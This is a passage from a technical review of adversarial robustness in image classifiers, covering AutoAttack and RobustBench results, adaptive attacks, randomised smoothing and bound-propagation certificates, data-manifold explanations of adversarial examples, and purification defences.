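Most researchers compare defences using AutoAttack, which runs four attacks on each image and counts the model as robust on that image only if all four fail. As *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) explains, two of the four are versions of PGD that set their own step size and use different loss functions. The third looks for the nearest decision boundary, and the fourth, Square Attack, needs no gradients because it tries random changes and keeps those that help. According to *Auto-ART*, AutoAttack's designers retested more than 50 defended models and found that the published robustness of many was more than ten percentage points too high.

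RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Bunzel compared its entries, as they stood in July 2026, with the best ordinary models for the same images. The table shows the most robust model in each track.

| Track | Unaltered images | Under AutoAttack | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
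| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

All four come from the same 2024 project, and Bunzel found nothing newer on the leaderboard. They add a step after adversarial training. *MeanSparse* (2024) describes it as a filter in front of each activation function that blocks small variations in an internal signal around its average, so that an attacker has less variation to exploit with a small perturbation.

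Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has improved slowly. The 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 45.8% under twenty steps of PGD, a weaker test than AutoAttack. By 2023 the leading model scored 71.07% under AutoAttack. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% in 2024, and the top leaderboard score rose to 75.28% later that year. The best robust model still misclassifies about a quarter of the test images under attack, in a ten-class problem that ordinary models have almost solved for unperturbed images.

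Robust models are also less accurate on unaltered images. Comparing a robust model with the best ordinary one exaggerates this loss, because the two often have different architectures. Where Bunzel could find an ordinary model with the same architecture, the average loss was 4.0 percentage points on the l2 track and 14.0 on CIFAR-100, with the other two tracks in between. A common explanation, which Durgule takes from earlier work, is that an attacker can reverse some patterns that predict the label well without exceeding the budget, so a robust model can't rely on them. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, found that putting more weight on robustness during training raised accuracy under attack and lowered it on unaltered images for both networks tested.

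### How much of the gap can scale close?

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to find out whether bigger models and more data would be enough. They trained more than 200 combinations of model and dataset and fitted a formula for the loss:

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta} + E,$$

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as the model and dataset grow, but *E* does not. They also allowed *B* and *E* to depend on how realistic the artificial images were. Even with perfect images, the formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%. Getting to that level would take about 10<sup>30</sup> operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time.

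The nearer predictions held up well. The formula implied that the previous best model was too large for its training budget, and a model with less than a third as many parameters then outperformed it with the same amount of computation. The 90% figure is much less certain because it extrapolates about nine orders of magnitude beyond the largest run, for one family of networks and one style of training.

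They then asked whether people could do better than 90%. Three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that their best model had got wrong, and got about 64% of them right. Assuming people would also get the other 7,371 images right, their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because they no longer matched their labels. In 39% of those, the model and most of the human labellers chose the same wrong class. Without the invalid images, the model's score rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

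This is a small study with the researchers as subjects, and the attack was not designed to fool people. Some of the shortfall is not due to the attack, because the same people mislabelled more than a tenth of these images before they were altered. Even so, the result undercuts the view of Addepalli and colleagues that 8/255 is too small to change what people see on CIFAR-10. Their view may hold for attacks on an ordinary network, but an attack on a robust network has to change the picture in ways that also matter to people, and 8/255 was enough to do so for about 7% of the test set. The benchmark therefore counts as errors some answers that a person would also give, but these are well under half of the model's errors.

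### Why measured robustness can only overstate the truth

A new attack can lower a model's robust accuracy but never raise it, because a failed attack does not rule out a better one. Plain PGD misses some errors because it minimizes the probability of the correct label, while an error only requires another label to be more probable. *SDM* gives an example with two perturbed versions of one image. In the first, the correct class has a confidence of 30.3% and the runner-up 20.2%, so the attack has failed. In the second, the correct class has 34.7%, but a wrong class has 57.5%, so the attack has succeeded. PGD favors the first version because its loss is higher (1.196 against 1.057). An attack that also raises the confidence of the strongest wrong class avoids this problem. On one defended CIFAR-10 network, it cut accuracy to 45.6%, compared with 51.5% under PGD. The 2025 paper on catastrophic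 overfitting reports a larger gap between attacks, with one model scoring 51.3% under fifty steps of PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack.

Gradient masking is a worse problem. A defence masks the gradient when it hides it without removing the errors, as in OpenAI's thought experiment about the model that outputs only the label "airplane". Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few levels before classifying the image. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so the model looks robust to PGD. But an attacker can compute the gradient as if there were no rounding, use it to perturb the image, and check the result on the real model.

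An attack designed around a particular defence in this way is called an adaptive attack, and such attacks have broken a large share of published defences. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Two years later, Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues broke all thirteen defences they examined. Many of the papers proposing those defences had already included adaptive attacks, but designers have little incentive to find an attack that breaks their own defence.

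In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) proposed a defence in which a slight change to the input can change the model's internal state abruptly. Wang warned that standard attacks would make the defence look stronger than it is, so Wang also attacked several smoother stand-in models, including the original classifier underneath the defence, and tested the resulting images on the defended model.

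Adaptive attacks take a lot of work, and they can't be standardised because they have to be different for each defence. RobustBench instead uses a fixed test and restricts which defences may enter, excluding, for instance, those whose gradients are zero. It also accepts stronger attacks from outsiders and reports the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each defence. This is a sensible compromise, but a leaderboard figure measures robustness only against the attacks tried so far.

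### Randomised smoothing

A certificate gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. If a method proves that no permitted change affects the answer for 60% of test images, and those answers are correct, then the true robust accuracy is at least 60%. Accuracy measured under attack is an upper bound, so the true value lies between the two.

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier *h* into one with certificates. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, asks *h* to label each copy, and returns the most common label:

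$$g(x) = \arg\max_k \; P\big(h(x + \eta) = k\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Each value in the image gets its own noise, with standard deviation σ. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that if the top label wins with probability *p*, above one half, then *g* gives the same answer for every change with an l2 length below

$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p).$$

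Here Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*, and Φ<sup>−1</sup> is its inverse.

The proof rests on how much two clouds of noisy copies overlap. When an attacker moves the image by a distance *r*, the whole cloud moves with it. If *r* is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds are nearly the same, so the vote cannot change much. In the worst case, where *h* has a flat boundary at right angles to the move, the top label's share falls to

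$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma\big).$$

Setting this to one half gives the radius *R*. For σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) is about 2.33, so *R* is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. After a perturbation of l2 norm 0.5, the usual budget on CIFAR-10, the top label still has at least 63% of the vote.

That radius is small in l-infinity terms. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, an l2 length of 0.58 allows changes of about 2.7/255 per value, a third of the usual l-infinity limit. On a 224 × 224 colour image, the same length allows less than 0.4/255 per value, which is smaller than the smallest possible change to a pixel.

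The noise is also much larger than the changes it protects against. With σ = 0.25, its l2 length is typically about 14, or 24 times the certified radius. The underlying classifier has to recognise images under this noise, so designers train it on noisy images. Goodfellow and colleagues found that such training alone hardly helped, but here the protection comes from the vote. More noise makes larger certified radii possible but blurs the distinctions between classes, so accuracy falls.

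Nobody can compute *p* exactly, so the method estimates it from a sample. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, then *p* is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and at σ = 0.25 the radius is 0.95. No image can get a larger radius from that many copies at the same σ and confidence level, and each certificate requires 100,000 runs of the model.

### Bound propagation

Formal verification can handle an l-infinity ball more directly. The simplest verifier starts with an interval for each input value, from $x_i - \epsilon$ to $x_i + \epsilon$, and computes the range of values each first-layer component could take. It then uses those ranges to bound the second layer, and continues layer by layer to the output scores. If the lower bound on the correct class's score is above the upper bound on every other class's score, no perturbation in the ball can change the predicted label.

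These bounds are always valid but can be very loose, because each step computes ranges without accounting for how the values depend on one another. Suppose two inputs can each lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Two components both compute the first input minus the second and replace negative results with zero. Their outputs are always the same number between 0 and 0.2, so the difference between the outputs is zero. Interval arithmetic gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2 for that difference. The bounds can get looser over many layers, and the verifier may fail to certify an image on which the model is robust.

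Better methods track some of the dependence, or split the problem into cases. A ReLU component that might be on or off gives two cases, and within each case it behaves linearly. With *n* such components there may be 2<sup>*n*</sup> cases, so exact answers are feasible only for small networks or small balls. Designers can also train a model to keep its bounds tight, though this usually lowers its accuracy somewhat.

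Bound propagation certifies the network itself deterministically, but it needs access to every layer and works poorly on large models. Randomised smoothing needs only the labels that *h* returns, so *h* can be any size, but the guarantee applies to the vote, not to *h* itself, and holds only with high probability. Both kinds of certificate remain valid when new attacks are invented, unlike a leaderboard score.

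### Between and beyond the balls

Adversarial training covers a ball around each training image, but an attacker starts from an image the model has not seen. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell asked how much data it would take for those balls to cover every point near the data manifold. They modelled adversarial training as a learner that is correct within a fixed distance of each training point and may give any label elsewhere. They compared it with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives every input the label of the closest training point.

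In their example, each class fills a flat *k*-dimensional plate, and the two plates are parallel and a distance of 2 apart. The classifier has to be right at every point within ε of either plate, where ε is less than 1. Let δ be the largest distance from any point on a plate to the nearest training point. The balls can have a radius of at most 1 before they meet those of the other class, and by Pythagoras they cover the required region only if δ ≤ √(1 − ε²). Nearest-neighbour classification can manage with δ ≤ 2√(1 − ε), because a point just above one plate is still closer to that plate's samples than to the other's. The number of samples grows as 1/δ<sup>*k*</sup>, so ball-based training needs more by a factor of

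$$\left(\frac{2\sqrt{1-\epsilon}}{\sqrt{1-\epsilon^2}}\right)^{k} = \frac{2^k}{(1+\epsilon)^{k/2}} \ge 2^{k/2}.$$

The factor is about 18,000 when ε = 0.5 and *k* = 20, which is about the dimension that Salvatore and colleagues estimated for photographs of one class.

The balls also fill very little of the space around the manifold. Another of their theorems implies that 60,000 balls around a 20-dimensional manifold in 3,072 dimensions cover less than 10<sup>−22</sup> of the region within ε of the manifold, if its 20-dimensional volume is at least ε<sup>20</sup>.

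All this assumes that the learner may do anything outside the balls. Real networks do much better than that, since the 75% on the leaderboard refers to balls around test images, which the model never saw in training. Nearest-neighbour classification is also not a practical alternative for photographs, because raw pixel distance is a poor guide to what they show. But the theorem does identify a real weakness. The training objective does not constrain the network in most of the region it is supposed to protect, so any robustness there comes from how the network happens to generalise. Robust training's need for hundreds of millions of artificial images is consistent with this.

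The training objective stops being useful when the permitted set extends too far from the data. If the set included every possible image, the set around each cat would include every dog, so the model would be trained to label every dog "cat" and every cat "dog". With ten equally common classes, the best the model could do is give each class a confidence of 10% on every input, because if it favoured one class on any input, the attacker could use that input against another class. Likewise, only a model that gives the same answer to every input could have a certificate covering all inputs.

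The correct label must stay the same across the permitted set, and an algorithm must be able to search or bound that set. It need not be a norm ball. Robey trained classifiers against learned models of natural variation, and also worked on certificates for such shifts. But someone has to specify the variation in advance and be confident that it preserves the label. An image of static has no correct label, so step 3 of the training procedure has no *y* to use, and a designer who wants the model to be unsure there needs a different target.

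Norm-ball training does not produce that uncertainty. Salvatore and colleagues found that even the most robust networks they tested confidently assigned classes to a far larger range of inputs than people would. Certificates do not help either, because they can exist for any input, including static. If a classifier answers "lion" for 99% of the noisy copies of a patch of static, randomised smoothing with σ = 0.25 guarantees that the answer will remain "lion" under any change of l2 length up to 0.58.

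## The data manifold: how far a change goes and in which direction

A norm limit restricts how far an attacker can move an image, but not in which direction. Direction may matter because networks learn only from natural images, which occupy very little of the input space. A popular explanation of why small perturbations fool networks is that they push an image slightly off the data manifold, where training did not constrain the network's output. The evidence for this is strong on artificial data and weaker on photographs.

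### Manifold, codimension and tube

A sheet of paper in a room is a two-dimensional manifold in a three-dimensional space, even when curled. If the data manifold has *k* dimensions and the input space has *d*, the codimension is *d* − *k*, the number of independent directions that lead off the manifold. The codimension is 1 for the paper and about 3,050 for one class of CIFAR-10 photographs, which occupy roughly 20 dimensions.

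Khoury and Hadfield-Menell describe what a robust classifier has to get right as a tube around the manifold $\mathcal{M}$, made up of every point within ε of it:

$$\mathcal{M}^{\epsilon} = \{x : \min_{y \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - y\|_p \le \epsilon\}.$$

The tube around a sheet of paper is a slab 2ε thick. The slab has volume, although an ideal sheet has none. Likewise, the tube around a 20-dimensional manifold extends in all 3,072 dimensions of the input space. The tube's shape depends on the norm, so no boundary is best in every norm. Ordinary test accuracy measures performance only on the manifold, so it is weak evidence of performance in the rest of the tube.

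To isolate the effect of codimension, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks to tell apart two concentric circles placed in spaces with more and more dimensions. The extra coordinates were always zero, so the task stayed the same, but the networks became steadily less robust. A nearest-neighbour classifier made almost no errors on the adversarial points that the networks misclassified.

High codimension also means that nearly every direction leads off the manifold. If an image moves in a random direction, the component along the manifold is typically $\sqrt{k/d}$ of the move's total length. With *k* = 20 and *d* = 3,072, that is 8%, so the move is at about 85° to the manifold. A perturbation can therefore be almost perpendicular to the manifold by chance.

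### Large, off-manifold and out-of-distribution

Brightening every value in a photograph by 8/255 produces what looks like the same photograph with a slightly longer exposure. An attacker can also change every value by 8/255, but use PGD to choose whether each one goes up or down. Both changes have the same size in the l0, l2 and l-infinity norms, but no camera would produce the second picture.

| | On or near the manifold | Off the manifold |
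|---|---|---|
| Small change | Every value rises by 8/255, as in a longer exposure | PGD moves each value up or down by 8/255 |
| Large change | The camera moves and photographs the same cat from the other side | Static replaces the photograph |

Whether an input is out-of-distribution is a separate matter, which depends on how often the process that generated the training data would produce it. If a dataset contains only daytime photographs of roads, a photograph taken at night is out-of-distribution, even though it is a natural image. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, argue that the term applies poorly to single images. One can test whether a thousand images came from the training distribution, but any particular photograph is extremely improbable, even one from the training set. They ask instead whether an image lies on the manifold.

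That question is also hard to answer for photographs, because lens distortion and compression artefacts make it unclear how irregular an image can be and still count as natural. The most informative experiments therefore use artificial images, for which the researchers know exactly where the manifold is.

### Where ordinary attacks go

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) builds a dataset of this kind from the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. A program called the decoder takes a list of settings *z* (the letter, the font, and how far to shift, shear, scale and rotate it) and draws a 28 × 28 image. The manifold is the set of images the decoder can draw.

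They attacked networks trained on these letters with l-infinity changes of up to 0.3, and then projected each attacked image $\tilde x$ back onto the manifold by searching for the settings that came closest to reproducing it:

$$\pi(\tilde x) = \mathrm{dec}(\tilde z), \qquad \tilde z = \arg\min_z \|\mathrm{dec}(z) - \tilde x\|_2.$$

This search kept the letter and font fixed. If an attack had worked by rotating the letter, the search would have found the rotated letter. Instead it nearly always returned the original image, so the distance to the manifold was about the full length of the perturbation, which means the attacks had left the manifold almost at right angles. Stutz and colleagues found the same on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold around each image from its 50 nearest neighbours.

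A nearly right angle is not specific to adversarial attacks. With the letter and font fixed, only six settings can vary in a space of 784 dimensions, so random noise would also leave this manifold at about 85°. Networks tolerate a good deal of random noise, so leaving the manifold cannot be enough to cause an error. The experiment does show that an attacker who is free to move along the manifold barely does so.

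Stutz and colleagues then forced the attacker to stay on the manifold, by changing the settings rather than the pixels:

$$\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta} L(\mathrm{dec}(z + \zeta), y).$$

The decoder can draw only valid letters, so every result lies on the manifold. For real datasets, the decoder is a generative model trained for each class. With a looser limit, the same method can make large changes. The paper's definition of an on-manifold adversarial example also requires the original label to remain the most probable one, so turning a 5 into a 6 does not count. The resulting attacks changed the content of the picture, for example by removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover.

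On-manifold adversarial examples exist, but they were much harder to find than ordinary ones. As the number of training images rose from 250 to 40,000, the networks' test error fell and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, while ordinary attacks succeeded about as often as before. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, the same mistakes a network makes on new test images, but found by deliberate search. Training on them improved test accuracy, though by less where the generative model fitted the data poorly.

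### Sixty-six million squiggles

Kindermans and Staats took this further with far more data. They trained a standard network to predict whether a curve drawn on a 60 × 60 grid crosses itself. A program draws each curve from 1,200 numbers and computes its label geometrically, so it can supply unlimited training data and recompute the correct label after any change to those numbers. The network was trained on 66 million curves, with no curve repeated.

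| Training | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean curves | None | 98.75% |
| Clean curves | On the manifold, the most damaging of nine budgets | 94.8% |
| Clean curves | On pixels, l2 budget of 0.15 | 12.86% |
| Curves with added pixel noise | On pixels, l2 budget of 0.15 | 92.84% |

A pixel change of 0.15 is very hard to see, but it made the network wrong 87% of the time. Restricting the attacker to the data manifold cut the error rate to about 5%, and training on noisy images cut it to about 7%.

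The remaining errors were also more understandable, because they were concentrated on difficult curves. Kindermans and Staats considered a curve more difficult the less its 1,200 numbers had to change to alter its true number of crossings. For 53% of the network's ordinary mistakes, the change needed was within the smallest distance tested, compared with 6% of all curves. On-manifold attacks also tended to succeed on difficult curves. Pixel attacks on the network trained without noise worked on almost any curve, including ones with a big, obvious loop.

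The on-manifold accuracy is an upper bound, like any accuracy under attack, and perhaps a loose one. The attack pushes a curve towards the other class, and with a large budget the curve often ends up in that class, so the network's new answer is correct. An attack that searched directly for mistakes might find more of them.

Kindermans and Staats describe noise training as inflating the manifold like a balloon until it contains the attacked images. Their noise had a typical length of 4.8, 32 times that of the attack. This may be why it helped so much, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues gained almost nothing from noise no larger than their attack. Even against the noise-trained network, though, most of the attack's power came from its off-manifold part. The protection also weakened as the images grew. At 120 × 120 pixels, an attack with the same change per pixel (an l2 budget of 0.30) reduced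 accuracy to 88.5%. Kindermans and Staats do not expect the method to scale indefinitely, because the volume the noise must cover grows exponentially, and they note that it worked much less well on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### Errors on the manifold itself

An attacker can find errors on the data manifold even when a network has learned it well, so leaving the manifold cannot be the whole explanation for adversarial examples. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) constructed such a case in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. The data lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the network has to classify which sphere a point is on. The codimension is only 1, so at each point there is only one direction off the manifold for an attacker to exploit.

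A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on another 20 million. An attack using a version of PGD that returns the point to its own sphere after every step still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues also proved that something like this has to happen. If any model misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere in *n* dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

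$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse normal function from randomised smoothing. The best a defender can do is gather all the errors into a cap around one pole. But nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator, so even a cap with 1% of the surface reaches almost that far. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% puts the nearest error within 0.10 on average. Cutting the error rate to one in ten million raises the limit only to 0.23.

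This is a counterexample to the idea that adversarial examples must be off the manifold, but it depends on the manifold having hundreds of dimensions. In 20 dimensions, the same formula allows the errors of a model with a 1% error rate to be as far as 0.52 away on average, and the attack found no errors in the spaces with fewer than 100 dimensions that Gilmer and colleagues tried. The manifold of photographs of one class may have too few dimensions for the effect to be severe. Kindermans and Staats add that a move of 0.18 cannot be called imperceptible, because a point on a sphere is not a picture. The errors were also avoidable, since a network built from squared terms, which suit spheres, learned a perfect boundary from the same amount of data.

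*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) argues that on-manifold attacks deserve more attention on real images too. It concludes that these attacks are also powerful, and that adversarial training neglects them because it concentrates on off-manifold directions.

*A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* defines a normal risk, from moves at right angles to the manifold, and an in-manifold risk, from moves along it. It proves upper and lower bounds on the ordinary adversarial risk in terms of these two, but it also proves that the ordinary risk can be positive when both are zero, so sorting attacks into these two kinds can miss some.

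A simple example shows how that is possible. The manifold is a floor, and the classifier errs only inside an infinitely thin vertical needle hanging above one spot. Practically no data point lies directly under the needle, so the normal risk is zero. The floor itself has no errors, so the in-manifold risk is also zero. But a diagonal perturbation can move a nearby point into the needle. If the perturbation budget is 1 and the needle's tip is 0.6 above the floor, every point within 0.8 of the spot is vulnerable. A slightly thicker needle would be less contrived and cause nearly the same mismatch. The paper nevertheless suggests that reducing normal risk alone may be a good way to make classifiers more robust.

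### Dimples and crowded features

None of this explains why the errors off the manifold are so close to it. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) argue that training produces a decision boundary that lies almost flat against the manifold. If the manifold is a sheet lying flat halfway up a box, with pictures of cats at some points and pictures of guacamole at others, the boundary passes just below every cat and just above every guacamole. These shallow dimples are easier to learn than vertical walls that wind between the clusters.

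An attacker then needs only a tiny vertical move to change the label from "cat" to "guacamole". The perturbation doesn't look green or mushy because it doesn't move the image towards real pictures of guacamole.

The dimpled model also accounts for a 2019 result by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues. They perturbed every training image until a network mislabelled it, then trained a new network on these images with the wrong labels. The new network still classified ordinary photographs well. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the perturbations contain real patterns that predict the class but are invisible to people. Suppose the boundary in the dimpled model passes a distance ε below each cat and ε above each bird. The attack moves cats down by 2ε, where they get the label "deer", and birds up by 2ε, where they get the label "cat". A new boundary that passes ε above the relabelled cats and ε below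 the relabelled birds is in the same place as the old one.

Shamir and colleagues tested the model by dividing the length of each perturbation by the length of its on-manifold part. On an artificial manifold of 128 dimensions in a space of 3,072, a random direction gives a ratio of 4.9. Attacks on two curved versions of this manifold gave ratios of 33 and 18, so their perturbations were much closer to perpendicular to the manifold than a random direction would be. On a flat version, the attacks' perturbations stayed on the manifold. The results were much less striking for real images, for which an image-compression network supplied an approximate manifold.

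| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio for a random direction | 7 | 4.89 | 6.48 |
| Ratio for attacks | 3.68 | 5.59 | 5.5 |
| How many times further an attack must go if it stays on the manifold | 3.64 | 6.23 | 5.70 |

On MNIST and ImageNet the attacks were less perpendicular to the manifold than random noise, but Shamir and colleagues note that the on-manifold part of an attack still accounted for only 2% to 8% of its effect on the network's scores. Attacks confined to the manifold also had to go four to six times as far as unrestricted ones. A network whose gradient pointed in a random direction would produce much the same pattern, because only a small part of the gradient would lie along the manifold. The on-manifold part of an attack would then account for about 2% to 4% of the effect, and a confined attack would have to go about 7, 4.89 and 6.48 times as far. For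 photographs, these tests therefore support only the claim that most useful directions lead off the manifold because most directions do, and do not show that networks are especially sensitive to perpendicular changes.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) gives a rival account based on the network's internal representations. It starts from the idea that networks detect more features (an ear, a wheel, a texture) than they have dimensions to represent them in. This is called superposition, and it forces features to share directions, so each active feature slightly activates others. On normal inputs few features are active at once, so the interference is small and the network learns to suppress it. An attacker can slightly activate many features that all interfere with the same target, until the total interference is too large to suppress.

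Gorton and Lewis tested this in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions. Making features rarer caused the networks to pack more of them in and become more vulnerable, while training the networks to resist attack caused them to pack in fewer. In a real image classifier, they could test only the effect of adversarial training. A tool for separating internal signals into features worked better on adversarially trained versions, which suggests less superposition. Nobody can yet reduce superposition directly in a real network to see whether the network becomes more robust, so the causal role of superposition there remains uncertain. Even in the small networks, the amount of superposition did not fully predict vulnerability.

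The two accounts may be compatible, because one describes where the boundary lies and the other describes a mechanism inside the network. But superposition does not depend on a data manifold, since an unusual combination of features would be enough.

### How much of image space a network calls "cat"

Salvatore and colleagues study the whole region a network assigns to a class, rather than just the boundary near photographs. They define a network's perceptual manifold for "cat" as the set of all images that it labels "cat" with more than 90% confidence. This set includes photographs of cats and any fooling images that the network labels "cat" with that much confidence. If the set is close to every photograph of a dog because it is so enormous, then small perturbations fool the network for the same reason that it confidently labels nonsense images.

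To explore this set, they start from random static and follow the gradient until the network's confidence in "cat" passes 90%. They repeat this many times and estimate the dimension of the results in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances $\lambda_j$ of the samples along their principal directions:

$$\frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

If the samples vary equally in 50 directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 50. The other estimate compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours and gives only a lower bound when the true dimension is high.

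| CIFAR-10, one class | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | about 10 | about 20 |
| Standard network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Most robust networks | about 250 | about 150 |

The paper's headline comparison of 3,060 with 20 mixes the two measures, but the gap is vast by either measure. The same gap appears in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. For captions such as "a photo of a bedroom", the participation ratio was more than 135,000 out of a possible 150,528, and it was just as high for a caption of random letters.

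The argument that a larger region lies closer to everything rests on a simplified model in which the region is an ellipsoid with *m* dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point in the input space is then roughly

$$\frac{d - m}{6} + \max\left(0, \sqrt{\frac{m}{6}} - R\right)^2,$$

where *R* is the root-mean-square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term covers the directions in which the region has no width, each of which adds 1/6 on average. The second covers the directions in which it does have width, and matters only if the point lies beyond the region's edge. With the radii that Salvatore and colleagues used, *R* is about 19, and the formula gives 509 for *m* = 20 and 13 for *m* = 3,060. (The formula treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. Their simulation of the actual shape gave about 50 at full dimension.)

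For *m* = 250 the formula gives 470. So reducing a region from 250 dimensions to 20 would increase the typical distance only from 21.7 to 22.6. If the simplified model were right, the most robust networks would already be nearly as hard to fool as people, but they still fail on about a quarter of attacked images.

The main evidence is therefore that, among 18 real networks, the more robust ones had regions that were lower-dimensional and further from random static, although nobody had trained the networks to have either property. In one of the most robust networks, a few samples from the lowest-dimensional regions, at 80 to 140 dimensions, were recognisable as a horse, a dog or a deer. In a somewhat less robust network, a dog and a horse were recognisable at about 300 dimensions. Nearly all samples from higher-dimensional regions looked like noise.

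A correlation across 18 networks is consistent with a shared cause, but also with adversarial training having two separate effects. Lowering the dimension directly and checking whether robustness follows would help tell these apart. The correlation is also imperfect. One network had a robust accuracy of 43%, but its regions still had between about 1,400 and 3,000 dimensions. It had become much harder to fool with small changes but still gave confident labels to a vast range of noise.

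Starting from static also builds in some correlation between the measured dimension and the distance, because static varies in all 3,072 directions. If a slight change is enough to make a network 90% confident, the resulting samples are still essentially static and will have nearly the full dimension, whatever the region looks like elsewhere. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the distance measurement starting from photographs, for the class "truck", and the results closely tracked those from static. That makes the distances more relevant to ordinary attacks, but it does not show that the region has the same dimension near photographs.

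The 90% threshold is also harder for robust networks to meet. Standard networks are often at least 95% confident on photographs they classify correctly, while robust ones average 60% to 70%. The measured region therefore excludes many photographs that a robust network classifies correctly, and part of the fall in dimension may reflect its lower confidence.

The measurements show that standard networks confidently classify nearly any image of random noise after a small adjustment to it, and that training against small perturbations reduces this but doesn't eliminate it. It is a reasonable hypothesis that this confidence and the networks' vulnerability to small perturbations share a cause, but nobody has tested it by experiment.

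### Pushing inputs back towards the manifold

If attacks push images off the manifold, a defender could try to move them back before classifying them, which is called purification. Defense-GAN (2018) uses a generator *G*, a network that turns a list of random numbers *z* into a realistic image. Given an input *x*, it searches for the *z* that minimises $\|G(z) - x\|_2^2$ and classifies $G(z)$ instead of *x*. This should remove the perturbation if the generator cannot reproduce it. PixelDefend (2018) adjusts the pixels to make the image more probable under a generative model.

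Diffusion purification, which Weili Nie and colleagues proposed in 2022, adds random noise to the input and then removes it in many small steps with a model trained to denoise images. The noise must be strong enough to mask the perturbation but not so strong that it erases the subject of the image. The denoiser fills in natural detail as it removes the noise.

Shamir and colleagues suspect that human vision does something similar, and think projection could become the best defence if anyone could define the manifold precisely enough. So far, adaptive attacks have worked well against it. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke PixelDefend and partly broke Defense-GAN. PixelDefend's purification barely changes an image, so an attacker can ignore it when computing gradients, as with pixel rounding. Against Defense-GAN, the three researchers first found adversarial examples among the generator's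 outputs, which a perfect projection would have left unchanged. Defense-GAN's actual search was too imprecise to preserve them, so this attack failed, but a second one succeeded 45% of the time.

Diffusion purification has resisted attacks better, but not as well as first reported. Its designers measured a robust accuracy of about 71% on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255. In 2023 Minjong Lee and Dongwoo Kim attacked the denoising process itself, averaging over its random noise, and lowered this to about 50%.

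Kindermans and Staats regard the failure of the early defences as practical rather than conceptual, because learning an accurate manifold is so difficult, but that difficulty is only part of the problem. The adversarial examples among Defense-GAN's outputs, like those of Stutz and colleagues, suggest that an attacker could still exploit the classifier's own mistakes even if the projection were exact. Projection can also hide that an input is strange. If someone submits static to Defense-GAN, it returns the nearest picture the generator can make, and the classifier labels that picture. To detect such an input, the system would have to check how far the projection had moved it.

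A manifold can also guide training. In *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment*, Xian, Yang and Yu (2026) apply this idea to datasets in which some classes have very few images. During adversarial training, their attack maximises the loss minus a penalty for moving away from the class's manifold, which they model in the network's internal features rather than in pixels. They report higher accuracy under AutoAttack than earlier methods on imbalanced versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also prove a bound on how far the true robust risk can exceed their training objective, assuming that regions far from the manifold have negligible probability. This assumption holds for natural images but can fail under attack, because an attacker can choose every input from those regions.

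## Large changes that leave the correct label in place

An unrestricted adversarial example is an input, made without a norm limit, that people label correctly and the model does not. The attacker may bend, recolour or partly cover an existing picture, or make a new one. Without a size limit, researchers can't assume the label is correct, so they have to ask people what the resulting picture shows.

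### Two definitions and four hard cases

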